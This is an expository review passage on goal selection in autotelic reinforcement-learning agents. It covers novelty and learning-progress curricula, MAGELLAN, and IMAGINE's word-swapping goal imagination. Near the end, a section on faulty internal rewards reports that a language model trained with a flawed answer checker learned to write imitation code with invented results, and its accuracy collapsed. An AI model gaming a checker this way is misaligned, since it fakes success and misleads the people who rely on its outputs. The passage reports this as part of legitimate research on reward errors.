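Colas and colleagues tabulate 27 autotelic systems by the type of goal they use. Twenty have target-state goals, and in eleven of those the targets are images. Of the other seven, three pose yes-or-no problems, two choose a balance between several rewards, and two select from a set of numbered skills, as DIAYN does. The table puts Go-Explore among the target-state systems, though the survey's text also describes it under yes-or-no problems. The newest entries are from 2021. The table records only the form of the goals, so it doesn't show whether the agents had already reached them. A range of target states set by an engineer can include many that the agent has never visited.

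The survey claims that an agent can only draw goals from the "convex hull" of goals it has already encountered, whichever source the support comes from. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the known points. The survey names IMAGINE, which composes new goals in language, as the exception.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. A Gaussian like RIG's has tails that extend beyond every recorded code, and GoalGAN adds noise to its generator's output. The version of Go-Explore with a goal-conditioned policy can aim for a cell next to its current position even if that cell is not yet in the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues found that exploring with this policy discovered over four times as many new cells as taking random actions. Goals inside the hull can also be new. Once the puck has been in all four corners of the table, the hull covers the whole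 surface, including places the puck has never touched. In a U-shaped maze, the hull also includes the wall, which the agent cannot enter.

The hull also expands as the agent explores. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this. Its agent picks a state from its stored experience at the edge of what it has explored, travels there, and then heads for its main goal. Each trip can extend the edge, although the intermediate target is always a state the agent has already visited.

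Limiting targets to visited states can lower an agent's success rate. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with an agent that normally picks intermediate targets from a pool of visited states on its way to a final goal. Replacing the pool with a generator trained on the midpoints of past trajectories, while keeping the rest of the method and the training budget the same, improved average success in both test mazes. The generator did better in four of five paired runs in a maze with two routes, and in all five in a maze where the agent had to find a rarely used gateway. A third version moved each generated target to the nearest visited state. This still helped on average in the two-route maze, but the gain at the gateway disappeared because the nearest visited state could be on the wrong side of the passage. Five runs per maze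 is a small sample, but the gateway result isolates the restriction to visited states as the cause.

Experience can also distort an agent's estimates of distance to a goal. *ViSA* (2026) addresses this problem in methods that use visited states as stand-in goals to learn an embedding in which reachable states lie close together. The embedding overfits to states the agent visits often and is inaccurate for those that are hard to reach. ViSA corrects this with artificial states that the policy could reach but has rarely visited.

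An agent can explore without familiar goals. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that pursues a single difficult target from the start, with no external reward and no sequence of easier goals. The representation it learns acts as an implicit reward that favours exploration until the agent reaches the target and repeating the success afterwards. But the experimenter supplies the target, so the result does not explain how an agent could think of one.

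In all of these systems the frontier can move, but φ, the function that determines which features of the state a goal refers to, still limits which goals the agent can set. If φ returns the puck's coordinates, every goal is a puck position, however large the table. The agent is still limited when φ returns the whole state. In *Planning as Descent* (2025), a goal is a complete state and the reward is 1 only for an exact match, so the agent cannot make an open drawer its goal without also specifying where everything else should be.

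Learned image codes are a harder case. Once Skew-Fit's robot had pushed the door open a few times, pictures of an open door entered its training data, and its goals began to include different door angles, although nobody had listed door angle as a goal variable. A camera-based agent can therefore acquire goals about objects and movements that its designers never specified. Each goal is still a picture for the final view to match, though, and Pong and colleagues acknowledge that not every task amounts to reaching a state. For example, a goal picture can't specify tapping out a rhythm on the table, because the arm can look the same afterwards as if it had never moved.

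## Does choosing goals by novelty, difficulty or learning progress produce new kinds of goal?

A robot arm that can aim for any puck position or drawer opening has to decide which one to practise next. If it chooses at random, it wastes time on goals it has already mastered and goals it can never reach. Researchers have mainly tried three signals for ranking goals: how novel a goal is, how difficult the agent currently finds it, and how fast the agent is improving at it. The choice of signal can greatly affect how much an agent learns, but it has much less effect on the kinds of goal the agent can set, because the signal only ranks goals that another part of the system supplies.

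### Novelty and the noisy television

A novelty signal favours whatever the agent has rarely encountered, as Skew-Fit does when it gives rare states more weight. But some things, such as television static, stay new forever and teach the agent nothing, and an agent rewarded for novelty or prediction error might never stop watching them. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain this failure by separating two kinds of uncertainty that a simple novelty reward treats alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which no amount of data can remove.

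*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards and soon found that random environments trapped the agent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by adding a television to a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television caused problems even for a curiosity method designed to ignore anything the agent cannot affect, because the agent could change what was on the screen. A process that isn't random can have the same effect if it is too complicated for the agent's model or partly hidden from the agent.

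In a more recent version, set in a grid world, Bastankhah and colleagues compared an agent that received a novelty bonus with their own agent, which pursues a single distant target. The novelty-driven agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of the 371 possible states, against 36% for the other agent, so it would seem the better explorer if judged by state coverage alone. But the noise had added states to the grid, and the agent learned nothing useful from visiting them. The television did limited harm, lowering the novelty-driven agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the single-target agent.

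### Difficulty and luck

Another approach is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those GoalGAN's agent reached between 10% and 90% of the time. An agent has little left to learn from goals it always reaches and rarely gets a useful example from goals it always misses. This rule would exclude the goal of reproducing a particular frame of static, since the arm would never manage it.

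However, an agent can't tell from its success rate why it sometimes fails. Suppose a lamp on the table switches on and off at random, and the goal is for it to be on when the episode ends. The arm succeeds half the time whatever it does, so the goal always has intermediate difficulty. The same happens if the arm's success at lifting the puck levels off at 60% because its gripper is too weak. Under this rule, the agent keeps practicing both goals even though practice cannot improve its success rate.

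### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's first remedy for the noisy-television problem was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Hou and colleagues use a modern version. One network predicts the next observation, while another estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest round of training. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current error. Static is as unpredictable after training as before, so it yields roughly zero reward. In tests with and without noise, this agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents with other intrinsic rewards, and scored higher on Atari games.

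For goals, the equivalent measure is the change in the agent's success rate. Let C_t(g) be the estimated probability that the agent reaches goal g at time t, and let N be the length of the comparison window. The absolute learning progress is

ALP_t(g) = |C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|.

The agent then practises each goal with a probability proportional to its ALP. Suppose the arm has four goals:

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | ALP | Share of practice | Share with 20% random choice |
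|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the puck | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Push the puck to the corner | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2/3 | 58% |
| Open the drawer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 32% |
| Lift the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The drawer gets a third of the practice because the arm is getting worse at opening it. Without the absolute value, learning progress on the drawer would be negative and the arm would neglect a skill it was losing. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for the same correction in models of human curiosity.

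The last goal shows a weakness of relying on learning progress. When the success rate stays at zero, learning progress can't be used to tell whether the goal is impossible or the agent just isn't ready for it yet. If the arm sampled goals strictly in proportion to learning progress, it would never try that goal again. Most systems therefore choose some goals at random, as in the last column.

Learning progress also takes many attempts to measure accurately. The true progress on the random lamp is zero, but the agent has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. With 20 attempts in each window, chance alone produces an apparent change of about 0.13 on average, which is more than the real decline at the drawer. Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because lucky and unlucky runs no longer cancel out. With 100 attempts per window, the false signal falls to about 0.06, but measuring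 takes longer. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) notes that measurement is more complicated for agents that can adapt to a goal over several tries. It suggests measuring progress in their performance after adaptation, but leaves this to future work.

### Stepping stones for robots

The humanoid robot that progressed from a joystick to a ball chose its goals by learning progress. Forestier and colleagues also tested this method on a simulated arm with sticks for tools and on an agent in the game Minecraft. In each setting, the agent usually chose an object based on its recent progress in moving that object, but 20% of the time it chose one at random. It then picked a random target for the object.

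The Minecraft experiment shows why the order of practice matters. The agent had to find a pickaxe, break some blocks with it and then push a cart behind them up a slope. Agents acting at random found the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and never moved the cart in more than 800,000 episodes. While practising moving to chosen places, an agent found the pickaxe about 10% of the time. While practising with the pickaxe, it broke a block about 1% of the time, and practising with the blocks led it to the cart about 8% of the time. Pursuing goals unrelated to the cart thus helped agents reach it, whereas agents that pursued only cart goals never moved it.

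It is less clear how much of this success was due to learning progress and how much to practising with many objects. The simulated arm could not control ten of the 15 objects on its table, including a cat and a dog that wandered about at random. By the end of training, the median agent had moved one of the sticks to 62% of its possible positions when it chose objects by learning progress, and to 37% when it chose them at random. But when the researchers removed the uncontrollable objects, random choice did about as well. In this experiment, learning progress helped mainly by steering the agent away from things it could not affect. A curriculum designed by hand gave broadly similar results.

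In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a single goal-conditioned neural network. Their simulated arm had four families of goals: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting it to a point and stacking it on another. Learning progress determined which family the arm practised and which it relearned from stored experience. In the run they describe, the arm learned the families in roughly that order. After about 80,000 episodes, it began to forget how to lift the cube. This raised the absolute value of its learning progress on lifting, so it went back to practising lifting.

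Forgetting of this kind is hard to produce on demand, so the researchers also simulated a sensor fault that shifted the apparent position of one cube. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while an otherwise identical agent that chose goal families at random needed 78,000. CURIOUS's advantage grew as the researchers added more families of impossible goals, up to seven, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. The researchers defined all the families by hand.

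### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

An agent can regularly test itself on four families of goals, but not on many thousands of separate goals. Testing 25,000 goals just once takes 25,000 episodes, and a single attempt is far too few to estimate a success rate. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) describe the usual shortcuts in *MAGELLAN*. One is for the agent to update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, which misses any improvement that carries over from practising others. Another is to track progress for groups of goals defined by an expert, which assumes that nothing carries over between groups and hides differences within them.

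MAGELLAN instead learns to predict the agent's competence. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to act in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. A second copy of the model takes a goal and a description of the scene as input, and a small added network turns its internal representation into a probability of success. The system trains this predictor on the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes and saves copies of it along the way. It estimates progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the predictions of the newest and oldest saved copies, without running extra test episodes.

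The predictor can also generalise from an outcome on one goal to similar goals, because training changes how its language model represents goals. If the agent succeeds in growing a carrot, its predicted chance of growing a tomato can rise before it has tried to grow one. When Gaven and colleagues instead froze the language model and trained only the small network on top, agents got no further than growing plants.

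In Little-Zoo, the agent can pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed the plants to young herbivores and feed the grown herbivores to young carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a particular scene. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent can't grow plants to feed the lion's prey. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores.

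Gaven and colleagues compared four ways of choosing goals, training agents for 500,000 episodes with each of eight random seeds per method. The first method chose goals uniformly, which gives each goal only 20 attempts on average. The second calculated learning progress from a separate success record for each goal. The third tracked progress in groups that the researchers had made from the goals' true categories, with all the impossible goals in a group of their own. The fourth was MAGELLAN. The researchers left out methods that regularly retest the agent, because these take too much computation.

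MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goals. The agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. It first picked a group when choosing random goals, so it could easily avoid the impossible ones, whereas most of MAGELLAN's random choices were impossible goals.

The researchers also checked how well each method predicted success on goals that were not in the training set. These are the average errors over training:

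| Category | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Growing plants | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Growing herbivores | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Growing carnivores | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The gap between 0.11 and 0.53 arises partly because a method that keeps separate records for each goal has no information about a new one, so it always predicts a success rate of zero. It scores perfectly on carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. The comparison with expert groups is more informative, since MAGELLAN came close to them without being given the categories.

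The researchers also replaced all the goals with unseen ones partway through training. If the agent was making progress at the time, MAGELLAN identified which new goals resembled those the agent was improving on, and it did about as well as the expert groups. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the agent with expert groups found a learnable goal sooner.

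The full goal space of Little-Zoo has almost 20 million combinations, about 92% of which are impossible. Gaven and colleagues used a smaller sample with fewer impossible goals, partly because choosing at random from the full space would have taken too long to find the first signs of progress. Even a good predictor of learning progress therefore depends on the agent occasionally choosing, by chance, a goal it can begin to learn.

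### Anticipating what a goal leads to

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) analyses this dependence on past success and shows that always choosing the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. Stepping stones violate the last condition. Past progress also provides no basis for choosing among goals the agent has never achieved, even if some of them are now within its reach.

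Their method asks a language model about both problems before training starts. The model estimates which goals would help with which others, and which existing skills would suggest that the agent is ready to attempt a new goal. During training, the score for practising a goal m is roughly

|LP(m)|^ρ × [w(m) + α · D(m)],

where LP is its recent learning progress, w its importance and D the value of the unsolved goals it is likely to help with. The constants ρ and α set how strongly progress and downstream value count. A smaller share of practice goes to goals with little or no success so far, according to how ready the agent seems.

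The researchers tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers resources, crafts equipment and meets various creatures. In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the average success rates over five runs were as follows:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
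| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the methods performed about equally well by the end, but the new one learned faster. Agents that practised only the target did not succeed at any of the four targets in the final evaluation. For the wood target, the new method had the agent practise collecting smaller amounts first, then moved on to 64 as the agent became reliable at those.

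These gaps overstate how weak learning progress is in general. Only the target mattered, so the version without the language model had no reason to prefer any of the other 255 goals over the rest. When all 256 goals counted equally, learning progress alone outperformed both uniform choice and intermediate difficulty. Adding the language model's estimates then sped up early learning, but agents reached about the same final performance with or without them. About 94% of the goals that agents achieved with either method were also achieved with the other. The estimates made a lasting difference only for agents that could reuse behaviour learned for other goals as a subroutine, whose average success rate was 31.3% with the estimates and 25.5% without them.

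### Do people track their own progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 adults to guess what cartoon monsters from four families liked to eat. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's preferences were random. After some practice with each family, participants made 250 guesses, choosing a family each time. The researchers told half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families because a test would follow, and let the others do as they pleased.

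The participants expecting a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for the others. As with the random lamp, they treated a low score as something to work on. The researchers then fitted a model of people's choices that combined each person's recent success rate with the recent change in it. This model explained the choices of more than 70% of participants better than a model based on either quantity alone. Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. Because the researchers grouped people by their choices rather than assigning them at random, the difference doesn't prove that tracking progress caused better learning.

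Children show a similar pattern. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game on a touchscreen preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Adults in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* also stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it. In all three studies, people chose from activities that the experimenters had prepared. The results support learning progress as an account of how people choose among activities, but they don't show how people think of new ones.

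### Selection and the goal space

The same is true of the artificial agents. A selection rule only assigns probabilities to goals already in the set it samples from, so it can't add new ones. If all the arm's goals are puck positions, even perfect knowledge of its learning progress can only help it choose which positions to practise. In CURIOUS and the Craftax experiments, the researchers fixed every family or list of goals before training. When Gaven and colleagues replaced MAGELLAN's goals, they supplied the new ones themselves, from the same categories.

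Selection can still indirectly add to the set of goals an agent can choose from when the agent takes its goals from experience, because well-chosen practice can lead it to states it has not reached before. But these new goals have to fit the existing format. In the Minecraft experiment, practice with the blocks led the agent to discover that it could move the cart, whose position the researchers had already included among its possible goals.

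A predictor like MAGELLAN's is more flexible because it can in principle score any goal that a person or another program expresses in words, so it could help filter the output of a more inventive goal generator. An engineer has still decided what counts as progress, which *Is this machine playing?* notes is true of curiosity-driven and goal-setting agents generally. Progress can also be trivial. An arm that learns to place the puck within 5 cm of a target, then 1 cm, then 1 mm would show learning progress throughout. This is one reason a system called OMNI separately tests whether a task is interesting.

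## Can an agent pursue a goal it has never seen achieved?

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that adds its own goals to the set it chooses from. IMAGINE receives sentences describing what it has just done, swaps words between them and practises the resulting goals. In a simulated world, it learned to grow plants although nobody had told it that plants could grow. This was the first clear demonstration of an agent benefiting from goals it had composed itself.

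### Animals, plants and a partner who describes

The simulated world, Playground, is a flat square in which the agent controls a hand. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, food and water. Every object is some shade of red, green or blue. The hand can move, pick up an object and put it down. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

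The agent receives a list of features rather than a picture. The list gives each object's type, position, colour and size, whether the hand is holding it, and how much each value has changed since the episode began. It does not label objects as plants or animals, so the agent can learn these categories only through language.

A hand-written program simulates a parent. At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal and the program places the necessary objects in the scene, including a suitable supply if the goal begins with "grow". At the end, the program uses short sentences such as "you grasp red door" to list what the agent has achieved. The agent drops the "you" and keeps the rest as a possible goal. The program never gives instructions or rewards.

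The partner's grammar has three verbs (go, grasp and grow) and can express 256 achievable goals. The partner describes 192 of them and never mentions the other 64, which Colas and colleagues kept for testing. The largest group of test goals, 44 of the 64, involves growing plants. The agent can learn from the descriptions that it can grasp plants and grow animals, but the partner doesn't mention it when a plant grows.

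Nobody had described the test goals to the agent, but it may already have achieved some of them without recognising them as goals. For example, it might have grown a plant by accident while pursuing something else.

### Swapping words

IMAGINE composes new goals with a simple rule. If two known sentences differ by only one word, the agent treats the two differing words as interchangeable everywhere. The rule comes from construction grammar, a theory in which children first imitate whole phrases and then discover which words can fill the same slot. For example:

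1. The agent knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", so it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable.
2. It also knows "grasp green tree".
3. It replaces "grasp" with "grow" and obtains "grow green tree", one of the 64 test goals.

The rule doesn't use the meanings of words, so it turns "grasp red door" into "grow red door", although doors can't grow. It also produces some nonsense. Because "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" differ by one word, the rule treats "any" and "red" as interchangeable and turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

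Once the agent has discovered all the goals its partner describes, the rule produces 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are test goals and the other 80 are impossible to achieve. Twelve of the impossible ones are malformed, such as "go left right", and most of the rest involve growing furniture or supplies. The rule covers 87.5% of the test goals. The eight it misses all contain "flower", a word the partner never uses. Colas and colleagues report a precision (the share of imagined goals that are achievable) of 45%, although 56 out of 136 is 41%.

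### Scoring a goal without any examples

After imagination begins, the agent draws half of its goals from the imagined set. The partner won't confirm success on the test goals, so the agent learns its own goal-achievement function, a yes-or-no classifier trained on the final states of its episodes. Each sentence the partner says is a positive example, and each known goal the partner leaves out is a negative one.

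The function examines one object at a time. Write s_i for the features of the hand and object i, including their changes since the start. A network encodes the goal sentence g as 100 numbers, from which the system calculates a list of weights α(g), each between 0 and 1. Another network, f, scores the weighted features:

r_i = f(s_i ⊙ α(g)),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The function returns 1 if r_i exceeds 0.5 for at least one object, and 0 otherwise.

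When Colas and colleagues inspected the weights for "grow" goals, they found that the function relied mainly on the change in an object's size. This explains how the function can recognise a growing plant without having seen an example labelled as one. Plants get bigger as they grow, just as animals do, and the function was trained on many examples of growing animals.

The agent also uses the function for hindsight relabelling. It compares stored experience with 40 candidate goals and favours those the function classifies as achieved. An episode in which the hand happened to water a tree can therefore become training data for "grow green tree".

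### How much practice on imagined goals helped

Colas and colleagues ran each main condition with ten random seeds and tested every goal over 30 episodes. The agents succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes on goals the partner had described. The table shows average success on the 64 test goals for two policy designs. The first applies the same network to each object and adds up the results, while the second processes the whole scene at once.

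| Policy | With imagined goals | Without imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same network for each object | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| One network for the whole scene | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Imagination produced a gain of 25 percentage points with the first design, which is far too large to attribute to chance, but made no significant difference with the second. Both versions used the same kind of goal-achievement function, so the agents with the unstructured policy also received rewards for imagined goals but could not use those rewards to improve their behaviour.

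Practising plant-growing goals changed how agents pursued them. Before imagination began, agents asked to grow a plant brought it food or water equally often, as they would for an animal. This was a sensible guess, but it could work only about half the time because plants needed water. When agents started to set themselves plant-growing goals, their goal-achievement function, which they had learned on animals, gave a reward only when the plant actually grew, and they gradually brought more water. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

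Even without the extra practice from imagination, agents did very well on some other test goals that the partner had never described, namely grasping a red tree, a fly or "any animal". They failed on flowers, because the rule could not produce the word "flower" and the goal-achievement function could not interpret it.

Practice also helped with goals the agent had not imagined. In one variant, Colas and colleagues randomly removed half of the goals the rule would have generated. On plant-growing goals, the agents did about as well on the goals they had never imagined as on the ones they had imagined, and better on both than agents without imagination. Practice at growing some plants apparently carried over to others.

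### When more of the imagined goals are nonsense

Removing half the goals was one of several changes that Colas and colleagues made to the generator:

| Generator | Coverage of test goals | Precision | Success on test goals compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping rule | 87.5% | 45% | Higher |
| Rule with half its goals removed | 44% | 45% | Higher |
| Rule with added nonsense | 87.5% | Lower | No significant difference |
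| Only the 64 test goals | 100% | 100% | Higher |
| Random strings of known words | Near zero | Near zero | No significant difference |

The ordinary rule did about as well as the perfect generator, so agents can tolerate a set in which more than half the goals are impossible. But the benefit disappeared in the third variant, which added a random string of words for every unachievable goal the rule produced. This would reduce the achievable share to about a quarter. With a fixed number of episodes, each additional useless goal leaves less practice for the useful ones. The goal-achievement function may also return arbitrary results for meaningless strings. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes or test what happens when all the additional goals are coherent but impossible, like growing a sofa.

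Exploration still increased in the third variant, because the measure of exploration does not require success. Colas and colleagues counted how often particular interactions occurred over 600 episodes, whether intended or not. An agent trying to grow a plant adds to the count when it brings the plant water, even if it can't yet do so reliably. They also counted attempts to feed furniture, which can never achieve anything. The generator restricted to test goals did not increase these attempts, since it never proposed growing furniture such as a lamp. Colas and colleagues show an agent trying to grow furniture in their demonstration videos, and compare this behaviour with a child feeding a doll.

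But nonsensical goals had a drawback. Agents given the third or fifth generator carried out fewer of the interactions that the partner described than agents that imagined no goals. Surprisingly, the generator with half its goals removed led to more exploration of the test interactions than the full rule. Colas and colleagues suggest that these agents practised each remaining goal more and so mastered it better, and they recommend using learning progress to select imagined goals.

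### Forming a goal, recognising success and learning to reach it

An imagined goal is useful for training only if the agent can form it, recognise when it has been achieved, and learn to achieve it. The experiments include a failure at each of these steps. The agent could not form goals about flowers because it had never received the word "flower". It could form random strings of words, but had no sound way to recognise when it had achieved them. With the unstructured policy, it could form plant-growing goals and recognise success, but could not learn to achieve them.

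Imagination helps when recognising success is easier than achieving it. An agent can tell that a tree has grown from its size, without knowing that trees need water. In a published review of *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020), a NeurIPS reviewer similarly explains the result by saying that a reward model that generalises is easier to learn than a policy that does. Practising imagined goals would add nothing if the policy already generalised perfectly, and the agent would have no useful signal to practise with if the reward model did not generalise at all.

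Recognition was far from perfect in IMAGINE. Colas and colleagues separately tested the function on 50,000 recorded episodes and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive results that are correct with the share of real successes it detects. It scored 0.98 on the described goals but only 0.64 on the test goals. A version that processed the whole scene at once scored 0.60 and 0.22, so they did not use it to train agents.

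### What wrong internal rewards would do

An F1 score of 0.64 could mean that the function mostly misses real successes or that it mostly rewards failures, and rewarding failures can do more harm to learning. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) corrupted the rewards of a simulated robot arm that was learning to reach for points. The arm learned with goal relabelling and DDPG, the learning algorithm IMAGINE uses. It could still learn when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as the researchers rewarded more of its failures. An agent can still learn a goal from the successes that are rewarded, whereas a false reward encourages it to return to the wrong place. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about reward models that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction.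 These models often gave high rewards for behaviour that didn't match the instruction.

Lin and colleagues flipped rewards at random, but a learned reward function tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, and an agent can learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by training language models on arithmetic with a faulty answer checker. Learning was only delayed when the checker consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format, but it could stop or reverse when the checker consistently accepted wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because training changed how often the model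 triggered the error. An agent that trains on its own judgments of success faces the same risk, although Playground is very different from arithmetic.

For example, suppose IMAGINE's function wrongly counted a plant as grown whenever food touched it. The agent would learn to bring food to plants and would record a success each time. The partner never mentions growing plants, and the function trains only on goals the partner has described, so the partner would not correct the error. Imagined goals improved behaviour overall in the actual experiment, so such errors cannot have dominated, but the agent has no way to discover them by itself.

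Colas and colleagues propose, but do not test, having an agent train several goal-achievement functions and discard imagined goals for which their outputs differ. This might remove strings such as "go left right", whose meaning is unclear. It would not necessarily remove "grow red door", since every function could correctly classify that goal as unachieved. It would also miss any error shared by all the functions.

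### What the designers supplied

IMAGINE starts without a vocabulary or a list of goals, but its design makes the problem easier. The agent receives a scene already separated into objects, with changes in size among the features. Without that information, a growing plant would be much harder to recognise. Every sentence also follows a rigid pattern, which suits a rule that swaps single words.

The partner conveys what matters by describing grasping and growing but not, for instance, the distance between two chairs. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that these descriptions directly steer the agent's exploration. The partner continues to help after the agent starts to imagine goals. The rule for arranging scenes ensures that an agent that announces "grow green tree" will find both a green tree and water in front of it. The agent still has to discover that it should take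 the water to the tree, but it doesn't have to discover that water must be available.

Colas and colleagues tested how much the agent relies on the partner's descriptions, with five seeds per condition. Agents with imagination whose partner was present in a random 10% of episodes did about as well on the test goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. They did significantly better than those agents when their partner was present only in the first 10% of episodes. Imagination also made up for a partner that gave only one positive and one negative description per episode. The descriptions were accurate in all these tests, and Colas and colleagues suggest testing a partner that makes mistakes as future work.

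The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the environment "quite simplistic" and asked for a richer grammar and set of goals. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) gives some idea of how difficulty grows with a richer grammar, though its agents received instructions instead of imagining their own. When the instructions combined shapes with either determiners or prepositions, agents succeeded on at least 76% of attempts at combinations they had not practised. When the instructions used both, there were 160,000 possible instructions, and agents succeeded 53% of the time after almost three million training episodes. They could not learn this combined task without first practising a simpler one.

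The experiments also don't compare the agent with ones that use states as goals, such as RIG or Skew-Fit. Colas and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would be difficult in Playground. A goal drawn from a model of past states might specify the positions of a dog and two lions when the scene contains three red cats. A language goal such as "Grow any plant" specifies less, so it applies in more scenes. The experiments therefore show that imagination improves an agent with language goals, but they don't show that such an agent learns more than an agent with state goals.

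### Later work on parts of the design

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (2020) extends IMAGINE with a different way to recognise success. Its agent, DECSTR, learns to arrange blocks into configurations defined by spatial relations before it learns language. Given a sentence, even a new one, the agent generates configurations that would satisfy it. The agent can then check whether the blocks match one of these configurations, instead of scoring the sentence directly.

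*Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (2021) extends the success test to sequences of events. In its Temporal Playground, a function checks whether a description matches a full trace of experience, which allows predicates such as shaking an object. *SAC-GLAM* (2024) turns Playground into a text world for a language-model agent and adds two-step goals, such as "grow green mouse then grow blue rose". These sequences make up 98% of its goals, but the agent draws them from a ready-made list. The Little-Zoo world that Gaven and colleagues used to test MAGELLAN is also built on Playground. MAGELLAN's predictor comes closest to the filter that IMAGINE lacked, since it learned to set impossible goals aside and grouped them by why they were impossible, but its goals and rewards came from the environment.

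A pretrained vision-language model could replace the hand-written partner. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model judges which simpler instructions a robot's failed attempts satisfied. The robot practises these instructions and combines what it learns to perform its assigned task. The model could provide descriptions where nobody can program a partner, but its mistakes would then cause errors in the robot's rewards.

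None of these systems repeats the full experiment, in which the agent composes a goal from words it has learned, scores itself and improves through practice. *MAGIK* (2025) also uses the word "imagination", but applies it to a network that relates an unseen task to a similar one the agent already knows.

### Is recombination creative?

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) argues that IMAGINE's goals meet the usual standard for creativity. They are novel because the sentences are new, and appropriate because the sentences follow the patterns of the language they come from. The goals also reflect that language's biases. If the agent's partner talks about objects and their colours, the agent imagines goals about objects and their colours.

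The case that an IMAGINE agent can generate novel goals is fairly good. The agent can target plant growth before anyone has described it, which an agent that samples remembered goals cannot do. The original paper calls such goals "out-of-distribution", but one NeurIPS reviewer objected to the term. Any unseen sentence lies outside a list of past sentences, but a good statistical model of the language would predict new combinations of familiar words, such as "Grow green tree".

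Appropriateness is harder to defend, because most of the imagined goals are impossible and the agent has no preference for the better ones. Margaret Boden, whose three types of creativity Soros and colleagues borrowed, sets a higher standard in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. A computer could combine pairs of ideas forever, she points out, but a creative combination also needs an intelligible link between its parts that makes it worth having. "Grow green tree" has such a link, since trees and animals are both living things, but the word-swapping rule doesn't use it. The agent learns that trees differ from doors only later, when it tries to grow them.

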